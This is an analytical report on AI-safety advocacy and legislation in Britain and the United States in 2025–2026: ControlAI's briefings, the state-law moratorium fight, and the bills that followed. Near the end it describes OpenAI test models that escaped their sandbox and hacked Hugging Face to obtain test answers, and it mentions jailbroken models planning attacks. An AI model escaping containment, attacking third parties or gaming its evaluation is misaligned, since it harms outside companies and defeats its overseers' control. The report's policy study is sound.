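The efficiency ranking depends on small differences in staffing. Zero Hour ranks above ControlAI if it had one person working on Parliament, but below it if it had two. The figure for Results UK means very little because lgonza divides the charity's current membership by its whole history, and many earlier members must have left Parliament. Greenpeace counted voters, so its campaign provides little evidence about recruiting legislators. It did show that public support is hard to turn into political commitments, since its door-knocking produced only 10,315 emails to candidates.

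ControlAI also had advantages that lgonza doesn't count. Rishi Sunak had already held a summit on the subject, Labour had promised a law in its manifesto, and the statement signed by famous people already existed. Even so, ControlAI did impressively well to get 125 legislators to sign a document that mentions extinction, given that it had three staff and no contacts. Staffers and MPs had told García Martínez that nobody would sign.

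The assessment sensibly acknowledges that it cannot separate the method's effect from the skill of the people who used it, that some parliamentarians might have reached the same view from the news, and that its search for earlier coalitions of this kind was not exhaustive. Its most important caveat is that gathering signatures is not the same as changing policy. It still concludes that funding ControlAI is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. The comparison does not support this conclusion, because it counts staff instead of money and doesn't consider any other work on AI.

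The Big Ask campaign is the most useful comparison because it won the law it sought. It persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than 100 organisations. Eighteen months after its launch, the government announced a climate bill, which became the Climate Change Act 2008. ControlAI has been briefing parliamentarians for two years, and the government has no plans for a bill on superintelligence.

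### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The House of Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, secured the first debate, on 8 January. He urged ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction", and feared they might have only about five years, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that tracks parliamentary business. Baroness Cass, an independent peer, thought even five years was optimistic (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

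The second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium. One speaker recalled Mary Warnock's committee, which in the 1980s proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The committee chose its limit before scientists could keep embryos alive that long, and it influenced rules around the world. This is an encouraging precedent for acting early, though few companies stood to lose billions from the embryo limit.

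On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 and that this would significantly affect the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Peers had therefore got a minister to repeat the forecast in public, but he announced no new policy and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute.

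On 18 March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supported ControlAI, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to the government's cybersecurity bill. It would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent co-sponsored it, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

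A minister could have used the powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days and report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including "superintelligent AI".

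This was a moderate proposal from a group that wants a ban. It covered only AI already available to many people in Britain or to essential services. That left a large gap, because it would not have covered a model that escaped during its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

The amendment came up for debate in the Commons on 16 June, along with many others (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The bill then went to the Lords, where Baroness Kidron proposed a change to find out whether its rules for digital services covered language models (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). In early September ministers were still only exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*,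 2026). In November a Commons committee still listed the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment as a gap in British law. So Sobel's amendment did not give ministers the power it proposed, although they had begun to consider a related one.

Sobel introduced a second measure on 8 September, this time to ban superintelligence outright. ControlAI wrote the bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating such systems in Britain and create powers to monitor and control the technology. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

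Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

The letter is better evidence of conviction than the 125 signatures because it asked for something the government opposed, whereas a Labour MP who signed ControlAI's original statement was asking the government to keep a promise in its own manifesto. Eleven weeks after the letter, Burnham proposed an AI safety agreement through the G20 that did not include a ban. The letter may have encouraged him, but he had also just received a warning from his government's AI Security Institute, and nobody has shown which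 mattered more.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

Outside Britain, ControlAI has had its best results in Canada. One employee with no experience in policy briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months. Miotti and colleagues report that this led to several hearings on AI's risks in the Canadian Parliament. Witnesses included three people from ControlAI; Malo Bourgon, who in 2023 had warned American senators about extinction; Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another group that campaigns on AI risk; the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler; and David Krueger of the campaign group Evitable.

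A hearing usually informs more legislators at once than a private meeting and puts the warning on the public record. The hearings show that one person can get a parliament to listen to a warning, though they have not yet led to a law. Because all the witnesses ControlAI names were already worried about advanced AI, the hearings do not show how well the warning stood up to experts who disagree.

The group also has one employee in Germany. Andrea Miotti reports that the total number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100 in roughly the first two months of 2026.

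In the United States, one or two ControlAI staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices by spring 2026. García Martínez met the parliamentarian in person in nine out of ten British briefings. In Washington, where members of Congress have far more staff to protect their time, the group mostly meets staffers. A staffer can pass on a warning but can't sign a public statement for the member, so the British method may work less well in Congress.

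### Objections to the campaign

ControlAI's success rate applies only to people who agreed to a meeting. Britain's national and devolved legislatures have about 1,700 members, and the group had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026, so roughly nine in ten members had not had one. Those who accepted may have been unusually open to the warning. ControlAI responds that it writes to everyone and that many who sign had never heard of the risk before. Its supporters come from a range of parties, which gives this response some weight. Only a randomised test could show how many would have signed without a meeting.

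Signing the statement also commits an MP to little. Its first sentence only reports what other people have said, and an MP can sign it and never mention AI again. ControlAI recognises this and also counts public mentions of extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence by lawmakers it has briefed. It had counted 21 in Britain when the statement had 120 supporters, so at most about one in six supporters had made one. García Martínez replies that signing felt risky to the first supporters and that each signature made the next one easier to get.

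ControlAI's most debatable choice is probably to demand only prohibition. It tells Americans that it does not support policies that leave the risk of extinction untouched, such as a moratorium on data centres. Miotti and colleagues argue that because a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, governments will settle for half-measures unless they understand that survival is at stake. This is a good reason to explain the risk plainly but a weaker reason to hold out for a ban, since mandatory incident reports or testing powers could pass sooner and would help governments notice if a company was close to superintelligence. Sobel's amendment suggests that the group is more flexible in practice.

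Some critics doubt that ignorance of the danger is why politicians fail to act. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the version of ControlAI's plan posted on online forums, objected that it treats politics as a matter of mistakes, when much of it is conflict between interests. Miotti and colleagues reply that almost nobody wants to die, so few people's interests conflict over an extinction risk. That is true only among people who believe the risk is real and high. British ministers have heard the warning many times, and they still have billions of pounds of investment to protect.

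Almost all the figures come from ControlAI. Anyone can check the debates, the amendment and the September letter, but MPs do not have to disclose their meetings, so outsiders can't verify how many took place or how they went. The group's forecasts are weaker still. It estimates that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on ASI, and $500 million about 30%. A footnote in the plan says these probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling", and a commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* asked why the second figure should be 30% and not 3% or 0.3%.

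## The fight over banning state AI laws, 2025–2026

In the summer of 2025, President Trump's budget bill contained a clause banning states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. American campaigners had about six weeks to get it removed. Their request was more concrete than that of ControlAI, which asked British parliamentarians to support laws that ministers had no plans to introduce. On 1 July, after thousands of people had contacted their senators, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

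The ban was a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. Congress usually preempts state laws by passing a federal standard to replace them, but this moratorium did not include one.

### How the ban got into a budget bill

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. A House committee added one to the budget bill the following spring, and the House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reports that on 3 June, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted she had not known the moratorium was in the 940-page bill and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that opposition to the moratorium only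 really picked up after the House vote.

The Senate's rules made a few votes decisive. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a budget "reconciliation" bill needs only a simple majority. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from a reconciliation bill if they have no real effect on federal spending or revenue. If the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, had ruled against the moratorium, its supporters would have needed 60 votes to keep it.

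Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His committee's text of 5 June applied the condition to $500 million of new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state that enforced its AI laws would lose access to the money. The parliamentarian approved a rewritten version later that month (Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025)).

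Opponents now needed a majority to pass an amendment striking the clause, and a tie would defeat the amendment. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting the independents who caucused with them. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, already opposed the moratorium, so if every Democrat joined them, the campaign would have 49 votes and need two more.

### The case for one national standard

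Supporters argued that because companies sell the same model in every state, 50 sets of rules would be costly to follow and the strictest state could set policy for the whole country. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals that were pending. A pause would give Congress time to write a single set of rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen backed the moratorium (Bellan, *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill*, 2025). So did Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill*, 2025).

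The argument for a national standard is good, especially for frontier AI, because a catastrophe would not stop at a state border and most states have few people who can judge a safety test. The argument for a moratorium is weaker, because Congress can override a harmful state law at any time, and companies would have had less reason to want a federal law once the state laws were gone. Nguyen points out that Congress has failed for years to pass a federal privacy law, partly because members cannot agree whether it should set a minimum that states may exceed or replace state rules.

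### Who objected, and what callers said

State officials from both parties objected early. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats (*Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*). Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the ban, according to Inside Privacy. Many of these officials stood to lose laws their states had already passed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer that her legislature had just passed protections for children and would not meet again for two years.

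Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) lists a petition coalition ranging from parents' groups to AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Musicians also had a stake, because Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had asked Altman in 2023 who would pay country singers, became the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate.

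Campaigners gave callers scripts, some of which survive. One set, written by people worried about catastrophic risk, is about 80 words long, or half a minute on the phone. The caller gives a name and home state, describes the clause (a ten-year ban in the budget bill, with no federal safeguards), and argues that experts warn AI could cause mass harm within a few years and that states would be unable to protect people. The caller then asks the senator to speak out against the clause and fight to remove it.

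This script was mostly well made. A staffer could log the call in one line as opposition to the AI moratorium, and the senator could do what the caller wanted within days. But the script gave no local reason, which is what congressional staff most want and seldom get. A Texan could have mentioned the new child-protection laws, or the rural homes that might lose broadband money.

The same campaigners wrote a version of the call script thanking Republicans who already opposed the ban, and another for swing senators in other states. Callers using the swing version described themselves only as a "concerned citizen", and those calls were probably wasted because many offices screen out people from other states. Another script asked senators to object under the Byrd Rule. That request became useless once the parliamentarian approved the text, and one commenter had already warned that daily calls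 about procedure might not change any minds.

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, offered a web tool that phoned users, suggested what to say and connected them to their senators' offices. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, made the most specific request. It wrote to senators asking them to vote yes on amendment 2763 and said it would include the vote in its public ratings of senators (ACLU, 2025).

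An office would have recorded these calls in much the same way, whether the caller feared extinction, cared about facial recognition or wanted to protect a singer's voice. This made the coalition look larger and more united, but it also meant that hardly any senator would have learned about AI strategic risk from the count.

The campaigners published several totals, and nobody independent has checked them.

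- More than 60,000 people had signed the petition by 17 June, according to Common Sense Media.
- Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group that led a coalition of more than 140 organisations, says its campaigns drove more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies". That wording may cover other AI issues as well.
- Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who campaigned against the ban, told Nguyen that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts" with their home-state senators around the final day.

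These figures cannot be added up, because one person may appear in all three and signing a petition takes much less effort than calling.

### The last day and a half

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The ban would last five years instead of ten, and states could still enforce laws on subjects such as child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's likeness without consent (Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*). Blackburn accepted partly because she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act, a separate bill that Cruz's committee controlled, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

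That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, published an analysis suggesting the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The exemptions did not cover laws that placed an undue burden on AI systems, and a company could argue that a strict child-safety law imposed such a burden. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

In Nguyen's account, Davis called Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, at 8am on Monday and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show *War Room*, whose audience often phones Republican politicians. Bannon then called Blackburn to say that his audience would back her if she dropped the deal. At about 6pm he announced on air that she had. Blackburn confirmed it at 8pm, and at 9pm she filed an amendment to strike the whole clause, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor. That brought the amendment to 50 votes,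 and it gained a majority when Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, signed on.

Davis had also been urging Trump's team to stay silent. Supporters of the moratorium hoped for a statement from the president at 1am, but none came. The Senate voted to strike the moratorium at around 4:30am on Tuesday, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Later that day it passed the rest of the bill by 51 votes to 50.

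The 99–1 result exaggerates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it, after conceding that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). Neil Chilson, who supported the ban, said afterwards that the near-unanimous vote was a way to save face. Once the amendment to remove the moratorium had a majority, Republicans gained nothing by defending an unpopular clause. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only dissenting vote, which seems to have had nothing to do with AI, since he reportedly opposed every amendment on principle. The main question is therefore why Blackburn and Collins backed the amendment.

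### What moved the senators

The moratorium still seemed to have the votes on Monday morning, after the state officials' letters, the petition and the first weeks of calls had arrived, so these were not enough by themselves to stop it. But they may explain why Cruz had to bargain with Blackburn, and some Republican senators made the governors' argument that their states had valuable AI laws (Axios 2025).

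The Byrd Rule did not stop the moratorium, but Cruz rewrote the clause to get around it, and the new version gave opponents another argument. According to Axios, some Republicans objected that it put popular broadband grants at risk. This gave senators from rural states a reason to vote against the moratorium even if they had no opinion on AI.

On Monday, Blackburn got the legal analysis, Bannon's call and his listeners' calls within a few hours of each other, and nobody outside her office can separate their effects. Bannon and Davis claimed credit for the victory, and Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists told Nguyen that they deserved it. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute largely agreed, and his view carries some weight because his group had also fought the ban and he was crediting someone else. But Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had talked her out of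 the deal. She also had her own reasons to abandon it. She had criticised the moratorium from the start, and five weeks later she announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee, where the moratorium would have constrained her.

Davis's claim that callers "lit up" the Senate's switchboards looks exaggerated. The Senate ordinarily gets about 40 calls a minute, so 9,000 contacts is less than four hours of normal traffic. If Davis's 3,000 people were distributed in proportion to population, about 60 of them (2%) lived in Tennessee, and Blackburn's office got perhaps 90 of the contacts. That is still enough to notice, since most of the effect of letters in the 2016 survey experiment with congressional staff came from the first 20.

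The callers' politics may have mattered more than their number, since a hundred calls from Democrats would not have made it safer for Blackburn to vote against the ban. *War Room* listeners are likely Republican primary voters, and Republican senators had feared that those voters would punish them for opposing Trump. With Trump silent and Bannon's audience opposed to the ban, voting against it became the safer choice.

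This was close to the ideal case for constituent contact, because the result depended on a vote or two. If ten Republicans were undecided, an effect of 5 to 12 percentage points, as in the field experiments, would amount to between half a vote and just over one. That could have been decisive, but it is small enough that the amendment might have passed without any calls. Comparing offices that got many calls with similar offices that got few would help show whether the calls changed the result, but senators do not publish their mail reports.

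### The defence bill and the executive order

The Senate vote stopped one clause, but companies still had the same reasons for wanting it. In November 2025, Republican leaders in Congress were again looking for support for preempting state AI laws (Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they wanted to do it through the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members find it hard to vote against it over one clause. Trump wanted the preemption language included.

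On 26 November a large group of House Democrats wrote to the leaders of both chambers to object, citing the 99–1 vote as proof that Congress had already rejected preemption. This somewhat overstated what senators had decided, but it was effective politics because 52 Republicans had voted with the majority. Republicans dropped preemption from the defence bill in early December (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). The proposal never reached a recorded vote, so there is even less evidence than in July about what changed members' minds.

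Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered "onerous". States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order also called for a proposal for a national standard. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration had to persuade judges, put financial pressure on states or get a law through Congress.

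The order also left constituents with no upcoming vote in Congress to influence. The president was the only elected official responsible for the order, and he would not face another election. Constituents could still ask their members of Congress to object.

### The federal proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and a cosponsor of the amendment that had killed the moratorium, responded that she was committed to developing a federal standard (*Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026)). In 2025 she had objected to removing state laws without replacing them.

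In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development. In exchange, frontier developers would have to meet transparency rules and report critical safety incidents. The draft also covered whistleblower protections and independent organisations to verify what companies did (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

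The bipartisan AI bill would override California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group as saying the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

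Senators Cruz, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a bill with stronger powers. Reuters made its terms public in September, citing anonymous sources. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

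| Attempt at preemption | State laws it would block | What it offered in return | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | AI laws in general, for ten years (later five) | No federal rules; access to broadband money | Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, November–December 2025 | AI laws in general | No agreed federal standard | Republicans dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that officials consider "onerous" | A request for a national standard | Signed, but cannot repeal a law |
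| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections, independent checks | Not enacted |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI laws; exact scope not public | Duty to prevent catastrophe; power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |

Supporters of preemption offered far more in 2026 than in 2025, probably in part because the July defeat and then the defence bill had shown that they could not get a ban without concessions. More states had also passed laws on frontier AI, which made a single standard more valuable to the companies, and the administration had become more worried about what the models could do.

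During the Senate talks in September, Cantwell publicly raised concerns in a dispute over how far the bill should go (Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar had both acknowledged that the talks had stalled. Cruz said his committee could now take up a bill only in the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

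Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026) sees this as an opening for light regulation that both sides could accept, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Congress could equally pass nothing, which would leave the states' laws in force.

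### Why blocking is easier than passing

Opponents could stop the moratorium with a majority in one chamber on one night, but supporters of a frontier AI law need a committee chair willing to take it up, a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. A few well-timed calls might decide the outcome at one of these stages but are unlikely to decide it at every one. The atomic scientists likewise stopped the May–Johnson bill much faster than they got a law they could accept.

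Opponents also do not have to agree with each other. Bannon wanted to punish technology companies, the governors wanted to keep their powers, and Encode worried about catastrophe, but all could ask for the same vote. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," said Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She thought it was harder to say what they did want. A law on frontier AI would have to settle who tests the models, who can block a release and which state laws stay in force. The 2025 coalition had no common position on any of these questions.

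A message that helps block one federal proposal can make it harder to pass another. On 21 June 2026, All Saints Episcopal Church (2026) in Pasadena produced a form letter for its members to sign and send to Congress. The letter covers jobs, credit, housing, surveillance and children, and asks Congress to oppose "any federal effort" to limit the states' power to regulate AI. That request made good sense as a response to the 2025 moratorium, but by June 2026 it also applied to the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode too many state laws, but he wanted Congress to fix it. An office has no simple way to log "support if amended", so it would probably count a letter taking Bullock's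 position as for or against.

Constituents can help pass a law by showing that they care about it, which may persuade a senator to spend time on the negotiations. They have little influence over the details of a bill they can't read. In mid-September nobody had published the text of the Senate bill, and the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests. A constituent who called that week could ask for a strong law but couldn't cite a specific amendment.

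## Closed briefings and a public incident, April to August 2026

While members of Congress argued over state AI laws in 2026, some were also learning how good the newest models had become at breaking into computers. In April and May they heard about it mainly from AI companies and government researchers, often in closed briefings. On 21 July OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped and hacked another company. Members introduced two bills within two days of that announcement, whereas they had taken five weeks to respond to the spring's news with a letter.

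### A roundtable, a demonstration and two classified briefings

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected customers use it. Nine days later a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and think-tank experts. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes several members' concerns about Mythos, but also a discussion that strayed to other subjects. One Democrat worried about federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots. A Republican feared that a model with moral scruples might refuse to let American forces kill, and another asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms.

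Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time. These members were already worried, but they did not share a view of what the danger was.

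Researchers from a counterterrorism centre of the Department of Homeland Security invited all House members to a more focused demonstration on 22 April, where they could try "jailbroken" models, meaning models without their safeguards. Nickel (2026) reports in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that the researchers had asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on a public celebration, and that the ordinary model refused while the altered one complied. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

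The session alarmed members. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "really scary" and wanted companies to attach guardrails to their models. But the researchers had just shown that people can remove guardrails, and Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, noted that most of the tools were easy to get. The session was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because a plan that a model writes fluently in three seconds may fail or add little to what a criminal could find elsewhere. The researchers concealed the models' names, so members could not tell which developers to question. The session covered only the danger of people misusing AI, and nobody quoted afterwards mentioned the danger of losing control of it.

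The next day OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to the Homeland Security Committee's staff. The public knows about the briefings from a committee aide and the companies, through Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered the new models, what they meant for power, water and similar systems, and a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American AI. OpenAI said it had also briefed several House and Senate committees and the White House that week. Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly.

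Secrecy is reasonable for details of unpatched flaws, but it also kept staffers from asking outside experts whether what they had heard was right.

### The Mythos demonstration and the letter of 13 May

On 13 May Anthropic executives gave members of the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos, one of the first of its kind in Congress, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). Members asked about safeguards, water systems and Chinese access to advanced chips. An aide who attended said the session reinforced how urgently federal agencies needed to use the most advanced American models to find flaws before adversaries did.

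That conclusion suited Anthropic, which was working to get agencies access to its models and was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. Members asked about the dispute. Anthropic's interests don't make the demonstration misleading, but showing officials how well a model finds flaws may also make them want it. Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, received a briefing on Mythos from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, who had less to gain than Anthropic.

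The same day, 35 House members (19 Republicans and 16 Democrats), led by Ohio Republican Bob Latta, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They noted that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it announced the model (Rep. Latta's office, 2026).

They made seven requests, chiefly for a plan to handle a surge in newly discovered flaws, early access to the models for trusted defenders, and a process for spotting sudden jumps in what models can do, including in weapons research and AI research. The process was to include "timely congressional briefings". They also asked which legal barriers Congress should remove. They wanted a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

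Anthropic's public announcement probably shaped this letter more than anything its staff said in private. The letter's footnotes cite only published material, mostly company announcements, news stories, government documents and think-tank proposals. None of the 12 members quoted from the April roundtable and demonstration signed it, though some signers may have attended a briefing.

In their letter, the members asked Cairncross to plan for emergencies such as the theft of a model, unauthorised access to one, Chinese copies, and the release of a powerful model with weak safeguards, but they did not mention a model escaping from its own developer. On 26 May, thirteen days after the letter, agents that OpenAI was testing first got onto the internet without permission, according to a September letter from Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat.

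The administration acted in June, though not quite as the members had asked. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities before release. On 12 June, the day the staff briefing was due, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline.

Congress held one public hearing on the subject that month, on 4 June. The witnesses came from Google, an industry body, a security start-up and a digital rights group (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). No one from Anthropic or OpenAI testified.

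Congress also risked losing an independent source of information about AI. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, about reports that officials had told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings (Sen. Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If the reports were right, members without a security clearance would have to rely more on what the companies chose to publish.

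### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

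The table shows who learned what, and when. Some of the dates are approximate.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity, but testing continues | OpenAI, in part |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face begins | Apparently nobody |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intruder, stops it and tells law enforcement | Hugging Face, then the FBI |
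| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice about an attack by an AI agent | Congress and the public, but not whose agent it was |
| Around 18–20 July | OpenAI realises that its own models did it | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility | Congress and the public |
| By 23 July | Someone briefs Kratsios | The White House, possibly earlier |

The companies' accounts partly conflict. OpenAI's first announcement credited its own security team with discovering the activity. But CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* reports, citing Reuters, that OpenAI noticed well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI conceded in its August technical report that it had not known about the breach for a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).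 The first public warning therefore came from the victim, in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

It is still unclear when the government found out who was responsible. A White House official told Reuters on 23 July that Kratsios had been briefed, but did not say when (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)). The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had reported the matter. Warner spoke with OpenAI employees only after the announcement. There is no public sign that anyone in Congress knew earlier.

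No federal law required OpenAI to tell them. Several states have laws on reporting AI incidents, but LawAI concluded that these arguably did not cover the breach and would have required very little information even if they had.

A duty to report incidents would have helped less here than it seems, because a company cannot report what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI went public within a few days of realising what had happened. The earlier warnings were the bigger missed opportunity. A rule requiring OpenAI to stop testing and notify officials when its systems first raised an alarm, on 27 June, would have alerted them two weeks before the break-in. Such a rule would also produce many false alarms, which is a real drawback, but one that banks and airlines already accept.

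### The kill switch and audit bills

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers of the most powerful models would have to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. They would also have to report incidents and preserve records for investigators. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

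According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million of computing power. Possible triggers include a model hiding its abilities or evading shutdown, at least ten deaths, at least $100 million in damage, and loss of control. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

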